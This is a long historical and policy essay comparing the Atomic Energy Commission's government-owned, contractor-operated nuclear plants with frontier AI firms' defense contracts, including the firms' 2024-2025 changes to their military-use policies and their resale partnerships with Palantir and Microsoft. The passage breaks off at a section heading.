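# Frontier AI firms as defense contractors compared with the contractors of the Atomic Energy Commission

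## Three ways a company can work for the government

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (later part of SpaceX), the leading American AI companies, signed contracts with the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Private companies had helped the government with a powerful new military technology before. From 1947 to the mid-1970s, General Electric, Union Carbide and other corporations ran the plants of the American nuclear weapons complex under contract to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency.

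The nuclear companies and the AI firms can both be called defense contractors, but their relationships with the government are very different. The nuclear companies managed government-owned property. The AI firms have mostly been commercial suppliers that own their models, sell the public access to them, and have the Pentagon as one customer among many. That description has fit less well since the start of 2026, because some of the government's pressure on the firms, especially Anthropic, resembles state direction more than ordinary purchasing.

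### Operator, weapons maker, commercial supplier

An operating contractor runs a plant or laboratory that the state owns, an arrangement officials call government-owned, contractor-operated. DuPont, for example, ran the Commission-owned reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina that made plutonium for bombs. Ramey, then a commissioner, wrote in his 1960s article *Economy in Government Contracting* that the Commission decided "what" and the company decided "how". He compared the two sides to a board of directors and its manager.

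The arrangement continued after the Commission was abolished. *Subpart 17.6* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, still describes the features of a "management and operating contract". Under such a contract, the government owns or controls the site and must keep a close relationship with the contractor's staff on matters such as safety, security and cost. The work is long-term and at least substantially separate from the contractor's other business.

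A weapons maker designs and builds to military order and sells the result. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter, is the clearest example. Nicastro (2024), in *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, a background paper for Congress, put the company's Pentagon contracts at $44.5 billion in fiscal year 2022, more than any other firm's. The company employs the engineers and manages production, but it depends on the federal government, which is effectively the only domestic buyer for most defense products. The Pentagon in turn depends on a few suppliers. It encouraged them to merge after the Cold War, and by the early 2000s the number of prime contractors, the companies that hold contracts directly with the government, had fallen from 51 to 5.

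A commercial supplier sells the government something that it developed for everyone. Under Title 41 of the U.S. Code, *Public Contracts*, a product counts as commercial if it is of a type that the public or private organizations customarily use for non-governmental purposes, and if the seller has sold, leased or licensed it to the general public or offered to. Microsoft, for example, licenses an army office much the same word processor that it licenses an accountant, and Nicastro places it among the large defense suppliers that earn most of their revenue from civilians. The legal definition also covers a product that has evolved from a commercial one and will reach the market in time for delivery. It allows modifications of a kind that commercial customers can usually order, so a special edition for the military can still be a commercial product.

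These categories describe contracts better than they describe companies, because a company can do government and commercial work at the same time. Throughout its years at Savannah River, DuPont also sold nylon on the open market as a private business.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Commission inherited its plants from the Manhattan Engineer District, the Army organization that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Politicians, military planners and atomic scientists argued for months over who should control the technology in peacetime (Buck, 1983, *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*). President Harry Truman gave civilians control by signing the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, and the Commission took over on January 1, 1947.

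The president appointed five commissioners, with the Senate's consent, to head the agency, and a general manager ran its daily business. A joint committee of Congress, a liaison committee of military officers, and a General Advisory Committee of scientists under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer watched or advised them.

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* established a state monopoly. It made it a crime for anyone but the Commission to own a facility for producing fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The Commission also owned the material itself. If a private laboratory lawfully made some with its own money, the Commission took title and compensated the laboratory. The Commission could manufacture weapons only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once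 a year. Information about making weapons or fissionable material became "restricted data", and passing it on with intent to injure the United States could be punished by death. The act also cancelled patents on inventions useful only for making weapons or fissionable material, again with compensation.

The Act let the Commission hire contractors, rather than use government employees, to produce fissionable material in Commission facilities. Contractors had to accept the Commission's security rules and frequent inspections, and they needed its permission to subcontract. Ramey recounts that the Senate committee that drafted the law saw these contracts as a way to reconcile a government monopoly with free enterprise. The Army had already hired corporations to run its wartime plants, and the Commission continued the practice in peacetime. Buck notes that the government had previously used this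 system only in national emergencies.

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb and war broke out in Korea, the Commission spent three billion dollars on new plants in the three years from October 1950. By the time Ramey wrote, early in Lyndon Johnson's presidency, more than 135,000 people worked directly in the atomic energy program, only about 7,000 of them for the Commission and the rest for contractors.

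The government's monopoly loosened outside the weapons plants. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let companies own reactors under license, and from 1964 they could own the fuel as well. The Commission then both regulated and promoted the industry, and by the early 1970s critics were attacking it for doing both. On October 11, 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law abolishing the Commission. On January 19, 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over its regulatory work, and a new Energy Research and Development Administration took over its research, development and production work. The latter became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

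### What an AI firm makes, and what the Pentagon buys

A frontier AI firm makes models, which are computer systems that take an input, such as a question or a photograph, and generate an output, such as an answer or a piece of software. How a model responds depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers. During training, the firm runs the model over huge quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The finished weights are a computer file. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, so a thief would want the weights. Most customers never receive them and instead pay to use the model over a network.

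In ordinary use, a frontier AI firm is a company that trains the most capable AI models of the day. The best-known products of these firms are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that is general in its output, adaptable to many tasks, and trained on broad data using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including those in any later rounds of training. A fixed number like this dates quickly, and the law requires a state agency to reconsider the definitions every year.

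The Pentagon buys access to these product lines. Its internal portal, GenAI.mil, is meant for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Gemini was the first model on it, and ChatGPT and Grok joined in August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes a product for office work on sensitive but unclassified material, including tasks such as filling in travel forms. In its announcement, the Pentagon promised "a familiar commercial experience". Commercial models also run on classified networks, including inside the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting system from the software company Palantir.

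One official's complaint shows how far the civilian market leads in AI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an anonymous official, who pays for Claude privately, says 20 minutes on a home computer can replace four hours on government systems. This is one user's impression, but a similar complaint would have made no sense under the Commission, when a private citizen could not lawfully own an ounce of plutonium, let alone a better grade than the government had.

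Frontier AI firms do not fit the commercial category perfectly. In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI tools for national security missions (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). A records lawsuit brought out the contract documents a year later. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), they show deals worth up to $200 million each for prototypes, briefings in both directions, and a later amendment under which OpenAI places engineers inside the military. Building prototypes to a military customer's needs is closer to a weapons maker's work, but the firms had developed the underlying models for the general market with money from other sources.

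The dispute with Anthropic is harder to describe as one between a customer and a supplier. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes". A customer that cannot agree on terms with a supplier normally buys from someone else, and the Pentagon did. But early in 2026 it also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal finding that shuts a company out of sensitive government systems on national security grounds. The Pentagon used two separate laws to do this, and courts have since ruled both for and against the government. A government that punishes a supplier for the terms it offers is not quite acting as a customer, though it has not taken over the company or its models either.

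### Six questions

The three relationships come apart most clearly over six practical questions.

- Who owns the asset? In the nuclear case the asset was the plant and the fissionable material. For an AI firm it is the weights, together with the data centers that train and run them.

- Who pays? The Commission financed its plants, repaid its operators' costs and added a fee. Ramey conceded that such a contract gives a company no profit motive to save money, and argued that it also removes the temptation to cut corners on safety. Investors and paying customers had financed the AI firms' models before the Pentagon bought any access.

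- Who guards the secrets? The 1946 Act required an FBI investigation before any individual at a contractor could see restricted data. AI firms have largely decided for themselves how to protect their weights. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want that to change, and hold that the security of the leading labs is "not a private business decision".

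- Who decides on use? It is easy to read too much into the 1946 Act here. As The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out, the law dealt with the manufacture and custody of nuclear weapons and contained no rules for using them. That authority lay with the president, and the companies that ran the plants had no part in it. AI firms publish usage policies that forbid certain uses of their models, and the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over whether a supplier's limits should bind the military.

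- What happens when a contractor leaves? The modern rules for operating contracts call for an orderly transfer of staff and work to the next company, and the plant stays where it is. An AI firm takes its model with it. In September 2026, about six months after the designation, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that roughly 90 percent of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other vendors. Michael also called it a mistake to have relied on a single model in the first place, whoever made it.

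- Who answers for harm? Atomic energy law, in the U.S. Code, allows the government to cover part of the public's losses from a nuclear incident and to cap what the responsible companies owe. The young law on frontier AI has so far mostly concerned what firms must disclose, and it can stop short of military use. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their models, but its definition of such a risk leaves out the "lawful activity of the federal government".

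## How General Electric, Union Carbide and others ran the nuclear plants

The Commission's operating contracts began as a wartime emergency measure. The Army needed factories to make plutonium and enriched uranium, which nobody had ever made in quantity, and it had reason to think the enemy was trying to make them too. The Army hired large industrial companies to build and run the factories.

### Why the Army hired companies

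The Army could have hired the people who ran the plants as federal employees. Davis writes in *GOCO History in DOE* (GOCO is short for government-owned, contractor-operated) that this would probably have failed even in wartime, because the government would have found it nearly impossible to recruit the necessary managers, scientists and engineers. Davis directed reactor development at the Commission in the 1950s, so this is an insider's judgment, but the Army's dealings with the chemical company DuPont support it. The Army wanted DuPont's whole engineering organization within weeks.

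DuPont did not want to take on Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, written jointly by the federal government, the University of Chicago and DuPont, describes how the company became involved. In August and September 1942 DuPont lent the university some chemical engineers for work that the Army described only as having great military importance. In October it agreed to help design a small chemical plant, still without knowing the purpose. The government explained the project in November and asked the company for an opinion. DuPont's people spent three days in Chicago and reported grave difficulties but no obviously fatal ones.

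The government then asked DuPont to produce plutonium on a large scale. DuPont suggested first comparing plutonium with two rival processes, and a committee of five, three of them on loan from DuPont, spent six days on the comparison. When the government asked again, DuPont again said it lacked experience. The government insisted, and the company signed a preliminary contract on December 21, 1942.

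DuPont had good reason to hesitate. By September 1943 scientists had made about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium, and the plant was supposed to make about a pound a day. Each reactor would contain some 1,500 aluminum tubes holding uranium and cooling water, and if 15 in the worst places failed, the reactor might stop. Radiation might then keep repair crews away for months. DuPont had never worked with radioactivity, although as far as anyone knew, no other American industrial company had worked with nuclear physics either.

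DuPont could give only rough cost estimates for the plant because it had not finished the designs, and it understood that speed, assured production and safety mattered more than cost. The parties divided the decisions in a way that outlasted the war. The university did the research and had to agree to the major technical choices, DuPont did the engineering, and the government decided how large a plant to build. DuPont worked out production schedules for one, two, three and four reactors, and the government's contracting officer ordered three.

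DuPont's fee was one dollar. The government also repaid the company's costs, including the salaries of the staff DuPont assigned, and received the patents. Time magazine reported in 1950 that DuPont had only just collected its dollar because the government had taken so long to close out the contract.

DuPont justified these terms during the war by telling the government that it was working "for national war effort reasons only" and should not have to risk its own resources. The government agreed to hold it harmless. In 1950 the Commission asked DuPont to design, build and run the Savannah River plants, which would make material for hydrogen bombs, and the company again took a fee of one dollar. Its president, Crawford Greenewalt, said openly that it had not wanted the work and had accepted only after assurances from the highest levels of government that the project was vital.

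Time attributed this reluctance to DuPont's reputation and its legal troubles. Critics had once called the company a "merchant of death" for selling munitions, and it did not want to revive the label. The government had also filed three antitrust suits to break the company up, and a profitable new weapons contract would have helped the government's case. This was the magazine's interpretation of the second job, and it does not prove DuPont's motives in 1942. Still, earning only one dollar made the company hard to accuse of war profiteering.

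### Who ran which plant

DuPont was determined to leave Hanford after the war. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Engineer District, extended the other expiring contracts at the major sites to mid-1947 but had to find a new operator for Hanford, according to *Postscript*, a Department of Energy account of the Manhattan Project's aftermath. General Electric took over in September 1946.

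By then the graphite cores of Hanford's three reactors had expanded with use and were distorting the tubes inside them. Engineers feared that all three reactors would become inoperable. In March 1946 the Army had put one on standby and sharply reduced the power of the other two to make them last.

As a reward, the new contract also had General Electric build and operate Knolls, a government-owned laboratory five miles from its home plant in Schenectady, New York, where it could work on developing atomic power. The company made electrical equipment, but the 1946 Act barred private ownership of large reactors. A government laboratory near its own engineers was therefore the obvious way into a business it could not yet enter on its own.

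Under the bargain, General Electric gained long experience of reactor design at public expense, but the Navy decided which problems it worked on. Davis recounts that Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor program, moved most of the early work on submarine reactors to Knolls and to Bettis, a laboratory in Pittsburgh that Westinghouse operated. Both became captive laboratories of the Navy's program.

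By 1951, General Electric made plutonium, handled construction, and did research and development at both Hanford and Knolls under a single contract, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Ninth Semiannual Report* to Congress (1951). The same contract covered running Richland, the town of 22,000 people where the Hanford workers lived, including its houses, shops, recreation facilities and bus lines. In September 1951, the Commission and General Electric announced a five-year extension, to June 30, 1956, according to Physics Today's *Plutonium Production* (1951).

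Union Carbide came to run nearly everything at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, except the town. During the war it had operated K-25, a plant that separated out uranium-235, the form of uranium used in bombs. K-25 used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter uranium-235 crosses slightly faster. Another company, Tennessee Eastman, ran a second plant, Y-12, which did the same job with electromagnets but worked in batches and needed many more people. By the end of 1946, K-25 could enrich uranium as highly as Y-12 at a tenth of the cost, according to a site history from Y-12 itself.

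Union Carbide took over Y-12 after Tennessee Eastman asked to be relieved of running it. On March 4, 1948, it also took over the Oak Ridge laboratory, which DuPont and then the chemical company Monsanto had run. At the end of 1950, the Commission chose Union Carbide to operate another diffusion plant, near Paducah, Kentucky. The Roane-Anderson Company managed the town of Oak Ridge, which had 30,000 people, and another company ran the buses.

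Other operators had narrower jobs. Dow Chemical made nuclear components for weapons at Rocky Flats, near Denver. The University of California managed the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and, later, Livermore. Western Electric, which made telephone equipment, took over management of Sandia in New Mexico after the University of California declined to continue. Engineers at Sandia turned the laboratories' designs into weapons the military could use.

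### How an operating contract worked

The Commission paid for different kinds of work in different ways. When it could draw up complete plans in advance, as it did for a new laboratory building at Oak Ridge, it advertised for bids and paid a lump sum. It bought some of the processed uranium for its plants at a price per unit, which it renegotiated every quarter.

The Atomic Energy Commission could not easily set a fixed price for running a plutonium plant, because the government's demand for bomb material might change from year to year and production methods were still improving. It therefore repaid the operator's costs and, in many cases, added a fee agreed in advance. An arrangement with such a fee is called a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract.

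Commissioner Ramey summed up the system as the Commission deciding "what" and the company "how". By his account, the Commission set or approved the program's objectives, long-range plans, budget and cost ceilings, while the company hired the staff, bought the supplies and ran the plant from day to day. The company needed the Commission's approval for subcontracts, generally those above $10,000, and for salaries above $25,000. It also had to satisfy the Commission that other wages and benefits were reasonable by commercial standards.

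In a typical large contract, the Commission paid an advance into a special bank account, and the company spent from it and accounted for the spending afterward. For bookkeeping purposes, the company was a branch office of the Commission. It kept its atomic accounts separate from those of its other business, under rules the Commission approved, and submitted financial statements every month.

Commission auditors then examined the accounts much as a public accountant would. This replaced a wartime procedure in which the contractor's employees, the Commission's staff and auditors from Congress's General Accounting Office had each checked the same vouchers item by item. The delays had irritated everyone, and managers had learned little about costs from the mass of paper.

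An operator could also be a supplier, which created a conflict of interest. General Electric or Westinghouse might want to use its own products in a job the government was paying for. A typical contract clause allowed this, but only at prices no higher than any other customer paid for similar quantities. The Commission could also demand competing bids, or buy an equivalent product elsewhere and substitute it.

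Thirteen field offices supervised the contractors from close by. According to Ramey, their staffs mirrored the contractor's, with government counterparts for the company's managers, engineers and administrators. These officials watched the work, talked with the company's staff daily and judged how well the company was managing. The Commission also formally reviewed the quality of management, the cost of the services, progress toward the program's objectives, and compliance with the law and the Commission's instructions. By the early 1960s the plant, equipment and land under this supervision had cost about $8 billion, and operations cost about $2.7 billion a year.

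The contracts left open how much control the government would exercise over the companies. One production contract, following the Army's wartime model, made all work "subject in all respect to the approval of the contracting officer". A contract for development work instead committed both sides to "a spirit of partnership and friendly cooperation". The Atomic Energy Commission explained that under the approval clause a company could work under complete government direction or have considerable freedom, depending on the job, the Commission's experience with the company, and how well the reporting worked.

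Dow's contract for Rocky Flats combined these features on a modest scale. The Commission chose Dow in January 1951, before construction had begun, and by the middle of 1953 the plant, worth about $43 million, was nearly finished. The contract then in force, which ran to June 30, 1954, reimbursed all of Dow's costs and paid a fee that the two sides negotiated every year. Late in 1953 they worked out a formula for setting the fee. Contracts that carried a fee commonly described the work that both sides expected. The government could change the scope of that work, but it might then have to renegotiate the fee.

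Dow had 928 people at Rocky Flats in mid-1953, and the Commission's field office there had 23. Six worked on security, four on operations, and the rest on management, administration, shipping and custodial work. Four people could not have matched Dow's production staff one for one, so at this plant, at least, the mirror image that Ramey described must have been much smaller than Dow's staff.

### What the companies earned

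Fees varied widely, and DuPont's one-dollar fee was not typical. Universities that ran laboratories generally received no fee. The companies that ran the towns did receive fees, and Congress thought some were too high. The appropriations act for fiscal 1951 barred the Commission from paying a fee of more than $90,000 a year for managing a community or $45,000 for running a transport system. The Oak Ridge bus company had already agreed in June 1950 to cut its fee from $90,000 to $31,200, in return for supplying fewer staff at its own expense.

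The fee was a poor guide to what the work was worth to the industrial companies that ran the production plants. The Atomic Energy Commission covered a company's head-office expenses through a fund against which the company had to justify each charge, an overhead allowance, or part of the fee itself. One company's fee might therefore be mostly profit, while another company used part of its fee to pay head-office salaries. A company could also benefit in ways the fee did not reflect, as General Electric did at Knolls.

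### Saving money without a profit motive

Ramey was defending the system against President Lyndon Johnson's drive to economize. Johnson had promised Congress in November 1963 that the government would get a dollar's value for every dollar it spent, and federal agencies were moving away from contracts that simply repaid costs. Pentagon officials had testified that fixed-price contracts saved 25 percent compared with cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, and that incentive contracts saved 10 percent. Under an incentive contract, the fee rises if the company beats a cost target and falls if it misses.

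Ramey replied that the Pentagon mainly bought weapons systems and their parts, so it naturally looked for a better way to set the price. The Commission, however, was hiring managers for plants it already owned, and it wanted them to change direction whenever the program did. By this distinction, the AI firms' agreements are mostly like the Pentagon's contracts.

There were strong practical objections to a fixed price. A company that had promised a set amount of plutonium at a set price would have needed a new deal every time the government changed its production goals. The Commission had also had bad experiences with fixed prices for new technology. It once ordered pipe for a large reactor at a fixed price, after carefully checking that manufacturers could make it, and then found that the known manufacturing process needed further development. A contract that repaid costs would have accommodated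 the changes more easily.

Ramey was skeptical of incentive contracts but didn't rule them out. They work only if both sides can predict costs accurately, since if the target is set carelessly, the company gets a windfall or a loss. Ramey asked why two sides that could predict costs that well wouldn't simply agree on a fixed price. Also, because the government owned the plants, a company could beat its target by neglecting maintenance and leave the government with a worn-out plant. Even so, the Commission was trying an incentive contract with General Electric at a weapons plant in Florida, and officials there liked the early results.

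Ramey thought that gains in quality and safety more than made up for the missing profit motive. The safety argument is reasonable, since a company that keeps none of the savings has less reason to skimp on shielding or inspections. But the production contracts were also meant to deliver set quantities of material on schedule, and a manager who is behind schedule can be tempted to cut corners even without a financial reason.

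Instead of profit, the Commission relied partly on competition between contractors. In 1953 its chairman told Congress's joint committee on atomic energy that each major activity had until then taken place at a single site, so contractors could compete only against their own past performance. With the new plants, General Electric at Hanford could compete with DuPont at Savannah River in making plutonium, and Union Carbide could compete with Goodyear, the tire company, in enriching uranium.

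The field offices compared the cost of the same product at different plants. Committees of accountants and engineers from the Commission and the companies visited one another's sites to find the less efficient operations. Headquarters used the figures to give more work to the cheaper plants. Ramey reports that the unit cost of every principal product fell over the following decade. He believed companies wanted to beat their competitors even when they earned nothing by it.

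How much of the fall came from rivalry is unclear. Ramey also credits better technology, and the clearest example supports this. Improvements in the diffusion process cut the operating staff of the Oak Ridge plant to about 5,000 by 1958, and better instruments and controls then helped reduce it to about 2,600. The Commission estimated that its cost-cutting efforts saved more than $95 million in 1963, about 3.5 percent of its yearly operating costs. That is a smaller share than the Pentagon's 10 and 25 percent, but the figures measure different things, and each came from an agency with a policy to defend.

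The best evidence for the profit motive comes from Ramey's own account. Once the Commission had enough experience with the reactor cores it bought for the Navy's submarines, it asked manufacturers to compete at fixed prices. The price of a core fell to about a third of the original price. The cores also came to last at least three times as long, so the cost per unit of energy fell about tenfold in ten years. Ramey partly credited experience and larger orders, but thought price competition had played a significant part.

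Several companies can make a submarine core to a known design, which was not true of a year's work at Hanford. The Commission seems to have thought that this difference would partly shrink with experience. When it hired Phillips Petroleum to run a new test reactor in Idaho, it agreed to repay the company's costs at first, and the contract called for the two sides to consider a fixed price after some experience of operating the reactor.

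### How equal the partners were

On paper, the government had much more power than the contractors. It owned the plants and the material, it could audit every account, and under at least some contracts everything the company did was subject to its approval. Its ability to use this power depended on how well its own staff understood the work. The whole program had about 18 contractor employees for every Commission employee, and Rocky Flats had about 40.

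Survey teams working for the House Appropriations Committee judged the Commission's accounting system an effective tool for managing operations. The Commission chose to quote this judgment in its own report to Congress, so it is weaker evidence than a hostile audit would be. The judgment also covers only the accounts, which can show that one plant spends more per pound than another but not whether a reactor design is sound or a cheaper process is possible.

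The companies' technical knowledge gave them influence over what the government built as well as how the work was done. When the Commission planned a new production plant, it generally turned to the company already running a similar one. That company designed the process, set the criteria for the rest of the design and obtained the most important equipment. Union Carbide did much of this for the Paducah plant, which it was to operate. The government still decided whether to build and how much to spend, but it chose among options that its contractor had helped to define. The Army had done the same when it picked three reactors from DuPont's schedules.

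Some people at the time saw this dependence as a problem. Time quoted Arthur Krock, a New York Times columnist, on the government's attempt to make DuPont bigger and smaller at once. Krock wrote that in a crisis the government had to call on the same organizations it was trying to break up in court. His argument applied especially to plutonium production, where only DuPont and General Electric had experience running a plant.

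The rivalry between plants somewhat reduced the Commission's dependence on its operators, because it could compare them with one another. But it still depended on General Electric at Hanford, where the company ran all the facilities and support services. According to GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, the Commission divided the site among several companies when General Electric decided to leave in the early 1960s, and the Department of Energy later kept that arrangement.

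## How AI firms dropped their bans on military use and found partners in 2024

At the start of 2024, two large American AI developers banned military use in general. OpenAI banned it for ChatGPT and its other models, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, banned it for Llama, a family of models that outsiders can download. Google and Anthropic had narrower limits on particular uses, such as weapons. By early February 2025, all four had loosened their rules, and military and intelligence users were getting access to several of their models through other companies.

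### What each firm changed

OpenAI was the first to drop its ban. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policy prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* compared this with the new version, in which OpenAI told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others". The new version kept "develop or use weapons" as an example of harm but dropped the reference to the military. OpenAI did not announce the change, and the change log in its *Usage policies* (2026) records only an update that day "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance".

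An army could now use ChatGPT to write code or process purchase orders without breaking an explicit rule. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix confirmed to The Intercept that militaries still could not use the model to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property. He would not say whether the general rule against harm covered all military use.

OpenAI said it removed the ban because it wanted to pursue some national security work. It was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develop tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. According to Naval Technology's *OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools*, a spokesperson said it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed such work. The old wording was unclear, but that does not explain why OpenAI removed the whole ban, since an exception for cyber defense would have covered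 the DARPA project.

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that it had written "contractual exceptions to our general Usage Policy" for selected agencies. The exceptions allowed "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", such as exposing covert influence campaigns or warning of military activity early enough for diplomacy. Anthropic kept its restrictions on disinformation, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. It also limited the exceptions to models it had rated level 2 on its own scale of AI risk.

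This approach let Anthropic change what a government customer could do without changing its published rules. A clause in those rules lets it tailor restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, an analysis of the company's terms, objects that the public cannot learn which exceptions Anthropic has granted. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in October that Anthropic planned to widen the exceptions by letting the Pentagon use Claude to conduct cyber operations, with a human involved, where it had previously allowed only tasks such as analyzing cyber threats.

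Meta also made an exception, but for a larger group. Llama's acceptable use policy had banned military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024, Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that the company was making Llama available to American defense and national security agencies and their contractors. Clegg did not mention the earlier rule. Meta extended similar access to governments and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*.

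Clegg named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Amazon. Some of the work was mundane, such as Oracle's use of Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, was doing work closer to combat. It had trained Llama further for tasks such as planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities, and *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reports that the result was called Defense Llama.

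Meta publishes Llama's weights, so customers can run the model on their own machines. IBM was offering it to national security agencies in data centers that the agencies managed themselves. In such cases, the developer has almost no control beyond the license. Clegg therefore said that the countries deploying the models were responsible for using them ethically and lawfully.

Google's rules dated from 2018, when its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project for which the company had developed AI to analyze drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and dozens resigned. Google responded with a set of principles that included a list of "AI applications we will not pursue". The list included weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to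 injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

On the same page, Google promised to continue working with the military in "many other areas", such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue, so its restrictions were never a ban on military customers.

Google deleted the list on February 4, 2025. Google's *Responsible AI* said the company would stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and assess whether the benefits of its work "substantially outweigh potential risks". In 2018, Google had applied a similar test to technologies that might cause harm in general, but had ruled out weapons whatever their benefits. It could now apply the same test to weapons projects as to its other work.

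### How a model reaches an analyst

Classified information is kept on separate networks, and a company needs government accreditation before it can offer software on them. The quickest way for an AI developer to gain access was to work with companies that were already accredited. In these arrangements, the developer supplies the model, a cloud provider runs it on approved computers, and a software company builds it into a tool that officials use, usually under its own government contract.

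Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in November 2024. Anthropic supplied its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and Amazon supplied the computing, including SageMaker, a service for running AI models. Palantir supplied its AI Platform, which links a customer's data to AI models, in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, one of the Pentagon's grades for classified networks. Palantir and Amazon were among a limited number of companies with that accreditation.

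An intelligence analyst with a large stack of reports would therefore use Claude through Palantir's software rather than Anthropic's website. The software sends the analyst's question and the relevant documents to Claude, which runs inside the accredited environment, so the documents do not have to leave the classified network. The companies expected officials to use Claude to find patterns in data, review documents and make decisions in "time-sensitive situations".

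The product came from the civilian market. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, promoted it by citing an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours, and he promised the government the same advantage. Amazon stood to gain twice because it was also a key investor in Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024).

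The developer's rules have to pass down the same chain. Anthropic's partners agreed to a special version of its usage policy for defense work. In Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that this policy is "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. An AI developer may therefore know little about the work its model is doing, whereas General Electric's own employees made the plutonium when the company ran Hanford for the Commission.

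Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by January 2024, hosted OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud and sold access to them. In May 2024 it put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, on a top-secret version of Azure that is cut off from the internet, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft, Palantir team up to sell AI to U.S. defense, intelligence agencies*. In August, Palantir and Microsoft announced that Palantir's AI Platform would use OpenAI's models in Microsoft's government and classified clouds. Palantir needed such a partner because its new software could not work without a language model.

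These layers make it hard for outsiders to tell who supplies the military. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) noted that OpenAI's work might not appear in contract records because another firm could be listed as the prime contractor. Some purchases still become public. In October 2024, The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024) reported that Africa Command, which directs American military operations in most of Africa, had bought OpenAI's tools through Microsoft.

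Resale may also have weakened OpenAI's ban while it was still in force. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarizes a Wired report, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon was experimenting with the models through Microsoft's Azure as early as 2023. If that is right, the January 2024 change affected the Pentagon's access to the models less than it affected what OpenAI could openly do in its own name.

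On December 4, 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company that makes military drones and a software platform called Lattice. According to ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the partnership was meant to improve defenses against enemy drones, so that American and allied forces could "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time". Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that the companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations.

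OpenAI's partnership with Anduril was closer to a weapons maker's work than the Palantir arrangements were. Claude on Palantir's platform was a general model that helped people read material and make decisions, and insurers used much the same model. OpenAI and Anduril planned to adapt a model to a military task, and its output would inform the response to an incoming aircraft.

OpenAI's rule against developing or using weapons was still in force. Its leaders reconciled the deal with the rule by describing the project as purely defensive, although a system for stopping drones could easily count as a weapon. In a statement on national security that October, OpenAI (2024) had described a formal process in which two internal teams checked every proposed use against its policies and values. The decision therefore rested on the company's own reading of its policy. OpenAI has since written this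 discretion into its public rules. The version that took effect on November 20, 2026 still bars weapons work and requires OpenAI's approval for any national security use, but it also lets the company grant exceptions to particular partners.

### Why the firms changed course

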